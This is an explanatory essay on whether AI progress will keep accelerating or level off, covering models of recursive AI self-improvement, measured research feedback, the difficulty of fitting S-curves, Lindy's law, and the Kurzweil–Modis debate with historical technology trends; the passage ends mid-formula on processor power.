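In the growth equation, every tiny improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. Real improvements take longer to have an effect, because an AI company has to design a better model, train it and put it to work before the model can help with its successor. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to get back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps.

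In the AI loop, each step lasts one generation time, and this changes the mathematics. Write $A_n$ for the level after $n$ turns of the loop and $f$ for the gain per turn:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + f(A_n)$$

If $f(A) = A^2$ and the level starts at 1, the corresponding continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If the level instead grows in steps, each adding $A^2$, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but the level is still finite after any finite number of steps, because each step adds only a finite amount. If every generation takes the same time, the level therefore can't reach infinity by a particular date, whatever the rate of improvement.

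Ord proves that the loop can reach infinity only if the generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and the gains don't shrink so quickly that their total stays bounded. Suppose the first generation takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, all of them together take two years. If the later ones instead take a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, the total grows without limit, although the first million generations would take only about 14 years.

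The size of the gains has little effect on whether a loop reaches infinity in a finite time. A loop that adds the same amount each generation will do so if its generation times shrink fast enough. If generation times have a minimum, no loop will, however large its gains are.

Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. An AI agent can rewrite its surrounding software in seconds, but it will probably soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same. Ord bases his argument on examples like this, not on measurements, so nobody knows whether the minimum would be a week or a year.

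He then describes how an intelligence explosion might go. To illustrate his phases with numbers, suppose each generation doubles $A$, the first takes 12 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no other limits, $A$ would reach infinity after exactly ten years. We can then add a minimum generation time of one month and a ceiling on $A$ of a trillion times its starting level.

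- **Phase 0.** People do all the research, and growth is exponential. In the example, $A$ doubles every 12 months.
- **Phase 1.** AI does more and more of the research, and the generation time falls. The growth rate rises, so growth is faster than exponential. In the example, this phase lasts a little over nine years and contains 24 doublings, a gain of about 17 million times.
- **Phase 2.** The generation time reaches its minimum, and growth is exponential again but much faster than before. In the example, $A$ now doubles every month.
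- **Phase 3.** The level approaches the ceiling, growth slows, and the whole curve levels off as an S-curve. In the example, the inflection point comes about 16 months after the start of phase 2.

The phases depend on each generation improving on the last by a constant proportion. If each generation added only a constant amount, growth in phase 2 would be linear.

Ord's correction rules out the most extreme forecasts, but it doesn't make rapid progress much less likely. He points out that AI could be dangerous even if it made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve. Each year would bring as much progress as ten years did at the old human pace.

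### Current measurements of the feedback

Cunningham, an economist at METR, and his colleagues have roughly estimated how strong the loop is today. They ask whether acceleration would be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep accelerating even if AI companies stopped adding staff and chips. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from the research group Epoch AI, and calculate that acceleration would be self-sustaining if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI speeds up their work, they estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents.

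According to the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, algorithms have to become roughly 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point. If research effort and efficiency rise in proportion, each one-point gain must therefore increase research effort by about 15% to produce the next.

At 9%, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another one. That 0.6 then leads to 0.36, and so on, for a total of 2.5 points including the first. A disease outbreak dies out in the same way when each patient infects only 0.6 other people on average. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a similar reproduction number for AI research, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. The number can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can be fast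 for other reasons while the number is still below 1. On Cunningham's figures, the feedback would multiply the effect of other improvements by about 2.5 but would not sustain itself.

The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty. The threshold depends on how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold per year, and the 15% threshold corresponds to the lower end of that range. Tenfold progress per year is about twice as fast in exponential terms, so it would cut the threshold to around 7%, below the 9% estimate.

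The 9% is uncertain too, because it relies on what people say about their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported roughly 4 times when it released its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers also merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues find these numbers hard to interpret but consider the upward trend clear, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

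They also describe a second way to estimate the gain: multiply the share of research spending that goes on running AI systems as researchers by how much a better AI system is worth compared with more copies of the same one. Older studies put the second number at 0.15 to 0.3. At those values, companies would have to spend between half and nearly all of their research budgets on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes the share it actually spends on this.

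Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it. Suppose two processes in training a model each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other. Total efficiency only roughly doubles, and then the growth spurt ends. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Software that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts like these because AI will probably be better at some parts of the work than others. It should help most where a computer can quickly check the result.

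Progress could also be uneven between AI research and other work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. The loop requires only the narrow ones. AI systems could therefore keep getting better at making AI more efficient while improving much more slowly at a job like running a hospital, if they lacked the data to learn it.

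Ord shows that whether a process runs to infinity depends on its whole future course, so a short stretch of data can't confirm it or rule it out. He regards a measured value above or below the threshold as limited evidence, and he suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times as well.

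## Telling an S-curve from an exponential before it bends

Estimates of the feedback in AI research are too rough to show whether progress will speed up or stall. The growth curve itself is also little help early on. An S-curve falls below an exponential from the start, but the gap stays tiny until a few doublings before the bend.

Two hypothetical quantities start at 1 and at first double every year. One has a ceiling of 1,000 and the other a ceiling of 1,000,000.

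| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 1,000,000 | Shortfall of the lower curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.99 | 4.00 | 0.3% |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 6% |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 20% |
| 10 | 506 | 1,023 | 51% |
| 12 | 804 | 4,079 | 80% |

After six years, the two curves differ by 6%, even though one ceiling is a thousand times higher than the other. If each measurement can be off by 10% in either direction, a reading of 62 in year six fits both curves.

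More measurements would help if we knew the exact growth rate, but we have to estimate the rate from the same data. An exponential that grows by 98% a year instead of 100% stays within about 2.5% of the low-ceiling curve for all six years. By year ten, the exponential has reached 926 and the low-ceiling curve 506.

The LessWrong post *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* explains that the term in the logistic equation that slows growth near the ceiling has almost no effect early on. In year six, the low-ceiling curve still grows at 94% of its original rate and the high-ceiling curve at 99.99%. Estimating the ceiling at that stage means telling apart two exponentials with almost the same growth rate.

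### Why fitted ceilings are unstable

Three exact points are enough to determine a logistic curve, but even small measurement errors can make the estimates badly wrong. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook generated 16 points at a time from a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, added random errors of about 0.05, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software failed to find a best fit when the points came from well before the inflection point, and also when they ran right up to it. When the points extended to 88% of the ceiling, the fitted ceilings ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. With points up to 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

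Cook's test makes early data especially hard to use, because an error of 0.05 is much larger than the true values at the first points, which are below 0.01. However, a reader who tried 10,000 early points got a good estimate of the growth rate but still couldn't determine the ceiling. A higher ceiling with a later inflection point produces nearly the same early data as a lower ceiling with an earlier one.

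In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier fitted an S-curve to data that came from one, refitting it each time a new point arrived. The estimates were very bad during the exponential phase, still wrong in the nearly straight middle, and right only when the data began to level off.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports the same pattern more generally. Sigmoid curves often fit past data well, but they predict the future poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. The fitted inflection point also tends to drift towards the present. Since a logistic curve's inflection point is halfway to its ceiling, this puts the estimated ceiling at about twice the current level. On the high-ceiling curve in the table, this error would give an estimated ceiling of about 128 in year six and about 512 in year eight.

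The best defence of S-curves is *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007). Modis, a forecaster who had fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 of them, admits that all fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling. He compensates by fitting the same data several times with different weights and keeping the highest reasonable ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

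Modis considers an error of that size normal. He and Alain Debecker ran some 35,000 simulated fits for *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994). They found that the estimated ceiling should be within 20% of the true one, with 95% confidence, if the data cover about half the fitted curve and each point is accurate to within 10%. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but a forecaster has to know that the data cover half the curve. If fits tend to place the inflection point at the present, early data will often look like half a curve when they are only the first few per cent of it.

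Modis also wants a reason to expect logistic growth, such as a population that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. He tells marketers that his forecasts allow for powerful new products from competitors, as long as such products also appeared during the period the data cover. But a kind of event that has never happened before could invalidate the forecast.

Real growth may not follow a logistic curve. In a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate falls steadily from the start. In some other S-curves, it doesn't start falling until late, and then it falls suddenly. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives the example of a new technology whose first buyers are enthusiasts. If later buyers behave differently, even accurate early sales figures contain no information about where sales will level off.

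In year six, then, neither someone who extends the exponential nor a sceptic can tell from the data whether a bend is near. The data fit both the low-ceiling curve, which bends in year ten, and the high-ceiling curve, which bends in year twenty.

Over the next few years, announcing the bend too early is the bigger mistake. If the ceiling is 1,000, the exponential forecast for year ten is twice too high. A sceptic who places the inflection point in year six expects the curve to stay below 128, so their forecast for year ten is at most about a quarter of the true value. Over a longer period, the exponential forecast can be far worse. With the same ceiling, it is about a thousand times too high by year twenty.

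### Finding the ceiling some other way

We can sometimes learn about a ceiling from facts outside the curve, as epidemiologists do. If each patient would infect three others in a population with no immunity, and people mix at random, the outbreak starts to shrink once two thirds of the population is immune. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* suggests drawing an exponential up to the known ceiling and then estimating how much later the real curve will turn.

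An estimate of the ceiling can help predict when growth will end, but new technology can raise the ceiling. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used estimates of the total recoverable oil to predict that American oil production would peak by about 1970, which it did. But production passed the old record in 2018, because companies had learned to extract oil from shale.

### Alexander's argument

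In his Astral Codex Ten essay of May 2026, Scott Alexander objects to people who assume that an exponential will bend just when they are looking at it. He mentions forecasts of solar power and a Wharton team's fit to data on AI tasks, but his simplest example is birth rates. In countries where birth rates were falling steadily, the United Nations kept projecting that the decline would slow, but it continued at the same pace. The decline has to stop eventually. Alexander thinks this may have happened in South Korea last year, while birth rates in Colombia and Chile are still falling.

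He chose these examples because they all failed in the same direction, and a critic could make a similar list of trends that people extended for too long. The examples show that knowing a bend must come doesn't tell us when it will come, but they don't show which mistake is more common.

Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will bend is to understand the process behind it. Forecasters only partly understand that process for AI. They know what data centres cost and how to build them, but not how long researchers will keep finding ways around data shortages, or why more computing power improves AI systems so regularly. Alexander argues that someone who distrusts their models should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something of unknown lifespan will last about as long again as it has lasted so far.

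The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians discussed how long shows would run. They expected a show to last as long again as it had already run, so a show that had run for two years would have another two years left.

Alexander explains the intuition with a geyser. Suppose you know nothing about geysers except that this one last erupted ten minutes ago. An eruption in the next hour then seems likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour would be an amazing coincidence. The usual formula for something that has lasted $a$ years is

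$$P(\text{it lasts at least } x \text{ more years}) = \frac{a}{a + x}$$

The chance of an eruption within an hour is 60/70, or 86%, for the first geyser and about one in 880 million for the second.

The formula assumes a Pareto distribution of lifespans with an exponent of 1, so half of the things that reach any given age go on to reach twice that age. Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, so it was seven years old when he wrote. The formula gives a 1 − 7/9, or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two years, and a median forecast of another seven years. It gives a 95% chance that the trend ends between nine weeks and 273 years after he wrote.

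Alexander says the trend should continue for another seven years "on average". Seven years is the median, but the mean is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to very long lifespans. An exponent of 2 would give a mean of seven more years, but it would also give a 40% chance of the trend ending within two years and a median of only 2.9 more years. Nothing about AI determines which exponent to use, and Alexander himself wonders what a Pareto distribution means here.

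A trend can also end by speeding up. Alexander applies the rule to the time until a trend "changes shape", and he mentions that AI systems that help with research might speed up progress. The 22% is therefore the chance of a break in either direction, and the chance of a plateau must be smaller.

### When the trend began

The result depends heavily on the starting date. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten) lists landmarks on the way to today's language models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the step-by-step reasoning of 2024. The trend could start at several of these, or in 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

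| Starting point | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within 2 years | Chance of lasting 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neural networks, 1950s | about 70 years | 3% | 88% |
| Image-recognition breakthrough, 2012 | 14 years | about 12% | 58% |
| Transformer, the design behind language models, 2017 | 9 years | 18% | 47% |
| Alexander's "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 41% |
| First reasoning models, September 2024 | 20 months | 54% | 14% |

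Lindy's law doesn't determine which of these rows to use. If we count from the last time the trend changed shape, anyone who thinks reasoning models sped up progress has to use the last row, while someone who sees them as one more step in a steady trend can use an earlier one. The choice depends on what drives AI progress, which Alexander's fallback was supposed to let us ignore.

People also don't notice trends at random moments. A trend attracts attention once it is large, so it may be late in its life by the time anyone argues about it. Suppose, for illustration, that people notice a trend only in the second half of its life, at a random moment within that half. A seven-year-old trend would then have a 44% chance of ending within two years, and the median time left would be only 2.3 years. Specialists who follow a field from its first results have the opposite bias because they see most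 trends early, so 22% may be too high for them.

### Gott's rule and the old dogs

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had already tried to derive the same formula from a general principle. Copernicus argued that the Earth isn't at the centre of the universe, and later astronomers found nothing special about the position of our galaxy either. Gott (1993) explains that an observer is probably in an ordinary place, because there are many ordinary places and few special ones. He applied the same reasoning to time. If you come across something at a random moment in its life, there is a 50% chance that you are in the middle half of that life, in which case it will last for between a third of its current age and three times its current age.

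*Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes Gott's account of how he thought of this method at the Berlin Wall. The wall was then eight years old, so Gott gave it a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. In *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, Gott used the method to estimate with 95% confidence that our species will last between 0.2 million and 8 million years in total. He later tested his 95% range on the 313 world leaders in power on one day in 1993. He reports in *Space Longevity* that it was correct for 94.55% of them, with one case still undecided.

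The physicist Caves thinks this success proves very little. Caves (2008) accepts that about half of the things going on at a random moment are in the first half of their lives. The world leaders were a sample of this kind. But to predict how much longer a particular thing will last once we know its age, we need to know how long such things usually last. Suppose people in a church light candles at random times and each candle burns for exactly ten hours. At any moment, about half of the lit candles have burned for less than five hours, but a candle that has burned for eight hours has only two hours left.

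To make the point, Caves asked members of his university department for their dogs' ages. By Gott's rule, each dog had a 50% chance of reaching twice its current age. For each of the six dogs older than ten, Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog wouldn't live that long. Gott replied that he doesn't bet. Caves checked in 2008 and found that all six dogs had died, so he would have won every bet.

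The formula is for things that don't age, so it doesn't suit dogs. Caves shows that it correctly predicts the future of something of known age only if lifespans follow the particular distribution that Alexander assumes. Caves still considers the rule the best available bet when we can't identify any relevant timescale, but he thinks we should use what we know when we can. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs hadn't won baseball's World Series for a century, and the rule gave them a 50% chance of going without a title for another 99 years. Caves pointed out that players and owners change much faster than that. If every team had the same chance each year, the probability of the Cubs going another 99 years without a title would be only 3.5%, and they did win in 2016.

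AI progress has some timescales of this kind. For example, spending that takes 1% of world output and doubles every year would reach all of it in less than seven years. The part of the trend that depends on accelerating spending therefore has less time left the longer it has lasted, whatever is true of the part that depends on new ideas. An early printed version of Lindy's law, by Albert Goldman in 1964, said nearly the opposite of the modern one. The comedians at Lindy's believed that each had a fixed supply of material, so the more often one appeared on television, the sooner his career would end.

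None of this refutes Alexander, who recommends the rule only to people who treat AI as a complete mystery. But few people on either side do. Someone who believes that data will run out by 2028, or that companies have already paid for the next two years of data centres, has better evidence of how long the trend will last than its age.

### Who has to prove what

Alexander puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some frightening level of ability. If they have a model of AI progress, he thinks they should say what it is, whether it includes the growth of data centres and improvements in algorithms, and why it disagrees with earlier models. If they have no model, he thinks they should explain why they don't use Lindy's law.

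That is a fair demand of someone who says "never", but a critic who says only that a forecast lacks support is claiming much less and doesn't need to offer an alternative forecast.

Lindy's law doesn't always favour predicting that a trend will continue, either. If the frightening level is two more years of progress away, the trend has a 78% chance of lasting that long, on Alexander's figures. If the level is ten years away, the chance is 41%, so the default forecast is that the trend will break first. Someone who expects AI to reach the level therefore has to say how far away it is, which can't be inferred from the age of the trend.

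Anyone who predicts that a trend will continue should also say what is growing, what drives it and how long those causes can last, and should give the forecast an end date. Others can check the forecast "This will hold for two more years, with a one-in-five chance of a break, because the data centres are already under construction", but not "This will keep doubling", which has no end date and will eventually be false.

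Someone who predicts a plateau needs to name what will run out, estimate how much is left, explain why nobody will find a substitute, and give a date. If they think the slowdown has already begun, they should be able to show it in new data, because a fitted S-curve tends to put the bend near the present whether or not growth is slowing.

People can act on either view before it is proven. A government that would need five years to prepare for very capable AI might reasonably start preparing if there were a 41% chance of it arriving, and an investor might hold back money because of a 22% chance that the trend breaks.

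### Whether to draw the bend at all

The LessWrong thread about the slogan was mostly an argument over charts. The person who started it thought that anyone who draws an exponential should also show where growth will end, even if they have to guess. He argued that readers who see a line rising forever make foolish decisions with their money, and that a forecaster who leaves out the bend can avoid being shown wrong about it.

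His critics replied that a model doesn't have to cover everything. Physics teachers treat a spring's force as proportional to how far it stretches, though this fails if it stretches too far. Someone calculating the path of a baseball treats gravity as constant, though it weakens with height. One critic suggested ending the chart before the exponential becomes unreliable. Another warned that people who draw S-curves tend to put the present at the halfway point when it may be at 1%.

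The commenter who made the baseball comparison later noticed a weakness in it. Gravity pulls the ball back to heights where the simple formula works, whereas exponential growth soon carries a quantity beyond the range where the exponential fits, and how soon depends on the ceiling. In the two-ceiling example, an exponential forecast made in year six gives 128 for year seven. The true value is 114 with the low ceiling and 128 with the high one, so the forecast is at most 13% too high. A forecast made four years ahead may be double the true value.

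An exponential is therefore good enough for a forecast one doubling ahead, even if the ceiling is fairly low. For longer forecasts, a single S-curve would falsely suggest that we know where the ceiling is. One participant proposed giving the maximum and the midpoint with error bars. Drawing several S-curves with different ceilings would also show the uncertainty, and readers could see how soon the choice of ceiling starts to affect the forecast.

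## Past technology trends as evidence

Forecasters who can't find a limit in the data on one technology can look at how others developed. People who expect AI to keep improving usually point to computing, which has become exponentially cheaper for most of a century. Sceptics can point to aircraft, whose speed record has stood since 1976. Either example is easy to dismiss as a special case, so it helps to know why each trend went as it did and how trends in general have turned out.

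### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil accepts that every way of building computers runs into a limit. His law of accelerating returns is meant to explain why computing as a whole can keep growing anyway. As Kurzweil sets it out, the law has four steps:

1. People use the best methods they have to develop better ones, so progress feeds on itself.
2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in it, so the growth rate itself rises.
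3. Each technological paradigm follows an S-curve. It grows exponentially until engineers have used up its potential.
4. A new paradigm then takes over, and exponential growth continues.

Kurzweil's main example is a series of five paradigms in computing. The first was electromechanical calculators, which the US Census used in 1890. Relay-based machines followed, and then vacuum tubes, which powered the computer that CBS used to predict Eisenhower's election win in 1952. Computers built from separate transistors supported the first space launches. The fifth paradigm is the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, and Moore's law describes only this one. In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) explains that engineers moved from tubes to transistors, which need no vacuum, when they couldn't shrink tubes any further and still keep a vacuum inside them.

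A made-up example shows how successive S-curves can add up to exponential growth. Suppose each paradigm improves computing a hundredfold before it levels off, and a successor takes over every 20 years. Computing then doubles about every three years. The doubling time rises to about six years if successors arrive only every 40 years, or if each brings only a tenfold gain, and growth stops if no successor arrives.

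So the law requires successors that arrive on time and bring large gains. No one in 1945 could have predicted from the curve for vacuum tubes whether transistors would do either. Kurzweil (2006) more or less concedes this in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, where he answers Kevin Kelly's criticism of his charts. He writes that a forecaster who extends an exponential must also make sure that the paradigms to support it are available "and will not saturate". The case for continued growth therefore depends much more on the candidates for the next paradigm than on the smoothness of the curve so far.

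Computing also fits badly with one part of Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, his 2001 claim that the time between paradigm shifts was halving every decade. Integrated circuits have been the basis of computing since the 1960s, longer than any of the four paradigms before them.

### Lanier and Tuomi on the choice of data

In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points that fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist could do the same with space exploration by starting with Sputnik, then Apollo and the space shuttle, and ending with the failed Mars missions of the late 1990s. That curve would suggest that space exploration was about to end. Lanier also imagined a "Kurzweilosaurus" who noticed that dinosaurs were getting bigger and predicted that their descendants would touch the moon.

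Kurzweil replied that the trends become clearer as he adds more data points, and asked whether Lanier thought that some calculating device from 1901 offered better value than the computers of 2001. He dismissed the comparison with dinosaurs because a larger animal isn't always better off, whereas more computing for the same price is always an advantage.

This is a good defence of the computing chart, which plots computing power per dollar. Nobody could reverse that trend by choosing different machines. It is a much weaker defence of his charts of milestones in evolution and history, because someone has to decide which events count, and there is no unit for the importance of an event such as the invention of the printing press.

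Even in computing, the shape of the growth curve is open to dispute. In 2002, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi examined the history of Moore's law and found that people had used the name for several claims about different quantities, with different doubling times. He argued that the common versions didn't match the historical record. In 1965, Gordon Moore himself gave a doubling time of one year, which he changed to two years in 1975. The law's survival is less impressive if people can revise its doubling time to fit new data.

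The economist William Nordhaus raised a related problem for Kurzweil's claim that growth in computing accelerates. In a 2007 study of computer performance since the nineteenth century, he found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A single shift from slow to fast growth bends the curve upward on a logarithmic chart, as steady acceleration does, but it gives no reason to expect the growth rate to keep rising.

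### Modis's claim that there are only S-curves

Modis, who spent much of his career fitting S-curves, thinks Kurzweil's exponentials are the early parts of S-curves with fairly low ceilings. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) calculates that when a logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, the corresponding exponential is 15% above it. He considers this the point at which the two can no longer be confused. The ceiling is then only seven or eight times the logistic curve's current level.

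Modis then looks for what Kurzweil calls the "knee" of the curve. An exponential curve has no knee, so Modis takes the word to mean the point when growth starts to have a serious effect on society. He argues that growth can't have such an effect below about 10% of its final level, just as a rabbit can still eat a seedling that is less than a tenth of the tree's full height. In three examples (American oil, world population and transistors per chip), he puts the knee at between 7% and 13% of the ceiling. By that range, if Kurzweil is right that computing is now at its knee, computing can grow at most fourteenfold.

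The rule about 10% is the weak step. Intel's 486 processor of 1989 had 1.2 million transistors, less than 0.002% of the number on a large chip today, and offices all over the world already depended on computers with similar chips. A chip's effect on society depends on what it can do, not on how close it is to some future maximum.

Kurzweil argued that new S-curves keep replacing old ones. Modis answers that such a series follows a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His example is the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries and then ended. But those discoveries ended because nature contains a limited number of stable elements. Kurzweil agrees that the larger S-curve for computing must level off by the time it reaches physical limits, but he and Modis disagree about whether it will level off much earlier.

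Modis deserves credit for giving numbers and dates, because we can now check them.

| Forecast by Modis | What happened |
|---|---|
| Transistors per processor grow at most eightfold after 2012 | They grew about thirtyfold by 2023 |
| American economic growth slows progressively from 2013 | It averaged about 2.5% a year from 2013 to 2024, up from about 1.9% in the ten years before |
| Internet use stops at 72% of people in the US and about 67% in the EU | It passed 90% in both |
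| The next world-changing milestone comes around 2033 | Open, and it depends on what counts as a milestone |

The first comparison uses Intel's Poulson processor of 2012, with 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M3 Max of 2023, with 92 billion. Modis fitted his curve to Intel's chips, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gap is too big for the difference in manufacturer to matter. He did allow for a second wave of Internet growth after about a decade. His successes include a forecast in an earlier book, which used data up to 1988 to predict that AIDS would level off at about 2.3% of American deaths in the 1990s. It did, before better drugs reduced the share.

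The exponential alternative in the same chapter did even worse. Modis had listed milestones in the history of the universe, and Kurzweil used the list in his book. When Modis extended the list exponentially, the new milestones fell in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. By 2022 there would be one every six days, and change would become infinite less than a year later.

In a reply published alongside Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complains that Modis attacks a claim he never made, that every exponential goes on forever. He says his law covers only the basic measures of information technology, such as calculations per second per dollar, and not the number of Internet users, the number of transistors on a chip, or GDP. This answers several of Modis's examples, but it is narrower than what Kurzweil wrote in his 2001 essay, where he called exponential growth "a feature of any evolutionary process" and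 applied it to technology in general. A law that covers only the measures that kept growing is hard to refute, so Kurzweil needs to name those measures in advance.

In 2001 Kurzweil said that computing power per dollar was doubling every year, and in his reply to Modis he said that the trend was still speeding up. It has since slowed. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu studied 470 graphics processors, the type of chip now used for AI, released between 2006 and 2021. Their calculations per second per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Over those fifteen years, that is a 64-fold improvement, compared with 32,768-fold if they had doubled every year. Exponential growth therefore continued, which Modis didn't expect, but it didn't accelerate as Kurzweil expected.

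Vinge, who also commented on Modis's chapter, thought the critical questions were how much computing and software it would take to reach superhuman intelligence, and whether progress would get that far.

### Allen and Greaves on software

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves accepted that hardware might keep improving but thought that software would hold AI back. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* outlines their argument that researchers would have to understand the brain scientifically, copy a brain in detail, or build something equivalent from scratch to get the software for human-level AI. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045, when Kurzweil predicts the singularity will happen.

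Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. According to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they held that as scientists look more deeply into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and increasingly complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes a passage that applies this to the brain, where closer study keeps revealing more variation among neurons. Insights also come at irregular intervals, so they don't follow anything like Moore's law.

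In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) objected that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book. In his earlier reply to Kelly, he had argued that the brain's design must be far simpler than the brain itself, because the genome contains the design and comes to only 30 to 100 million bytes without its repetitions. This shows that a short recipe can produce a brain, but not that scientists can understand the recipe quickly, because cells carry it out through chemistry that nobody can fully simulate.

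Kurzweil also denied that software was standing still. In his reply to Modis, he cited a production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 in the speedup, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This is a single, favourable example. Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubles every six years, far more slowly than hardware improves.

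AI Impacts commented that Allen's claims were too qualitative to evaluate. Slow progress with a long way to go may or may not reach its goal by 2045, and nobody can tell which without measuring its speed.

Allen and Greaves have turned out to be right about brain science. In 2006 Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the principles behind the brain's several hundred regions by about 2026. They are still far from that. In 2024 neuroscientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

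But Allen and Greaves also wrote that, without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can’t create the software that could spark the singularity". This claim looks much less secure. Developers built today's language models by training large neural networks on text, without a deep understanding of human cognition or even of how the finished networks work. Allen and Greaves thought AI research was far from building an equivalent of the brain from scratch, but that approach has progressed fastest. Both sides had assumed that progress in AI would mostly depend on advances in brain science.

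### Why the airspeed record stopped

Transport is a standard counterexample to Kurzweil's law. A commenter on LessWrong's *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near* lists it among the technologies in which decades of extremely rapid progress gave way to decades of stagnation. The official speed record for aircraft is the clearest case:

| Year | Record (km/h) | Aircraft | Doubling time since the previous row |
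|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 41 | Santos-Dumont's biplane | |
| 1913 | 204 | Racing monoplane | 3 years |
| 1934 | 709 | Propeller-driven seaplane | 12 years |
| 1956 | 1,822 | Supersonic jet | 16 years |
| 1976 | 3,530 | SR-71 spy plane | 21 years |

Nobody has broken the 1976 record. If speed had kept doubling every 21 years, the record would now be above 18,000 km/h.

For a while, aviation followed Kurzweil's pattern. Propellers become inefficient as their tips approach the speed of sound, and by the 1940s the fastest propeller planes were close to that limit. The jet engine took over and raised the speed record almost fivefold. Rocket engines were a faster successor to the jet, but nobody could turn them into a useful aircraft. The X-15 rocket plane reached 7,274 km/h in 1967, but it had to be dropped from a bomber, and its engine burned for only a minute or two.

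The physical reasons are drag and heat. At a given height, drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so an aircraft that flies twice as fast needs about four times as much energy per kilometre and eight times as much power. Pilots can reduce drag by flying higher, where the air is thinner, but this doesn't solve the heating. Air that piles up against the front of an aircraft reaches a temperature of about

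$$T_0 = T(1 + 0.2M^2)$$

where $T$ is the temperature of the surrounding air in kelvins and $M$ is the speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. With outside air at 217 kelvins (−56 °C), this gives 117 °C at twice the speed of sound, 388 °C at 3.2 times, close to the SR-71's top speed, and about 1,500 °C at six times. Aluminium is good enough for the first, but the SR-71 needed titanium, and an aircraft at six times the speed of sound would need exotic materials or active cooling.

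The economic reasons were just as important. Concorde flew about 100 passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it used several times as much fuel per passenger as a jumbo jet. In 1973 American regulators banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the sonic boom, which ruled out many of the best routes. Air forces also lost interest, because satellites could take reconnaissance photographs and missiles could take over missions that required high speed.

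Kurzweil instead attributes the stagnation to transport being at the top of its S-curve, because phone calls and virtual meetings have met much of the need for it. Passenger numbers don't support this. Airlines carried about 1.7 billion people in 2001 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. People wanted to fly more than ever, but they cared more about cheap tickets than speed. Manufacturers responded with more efficient planes, and the average new airliner of 2014 burned about 45% less fuel per passenger-kilometre than one from 1968.

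### Which parts of Moore's law slowed

Processor clock speeds rose quickly for about three decades, then slowed sharply. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, ran at 0.74 megahertz, or 740,000 cycles per second. By 2004 the company was selling chips that ran at 3,800 megahertz, an increase of about twelve doublings in 33 years. The fastest desktop processors today reach about 6,000 megahertz, less than one more doubling in two decades.

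The cause, again, was heat. The power a transistor uses for switching is proportional to

$$CV^2f$$

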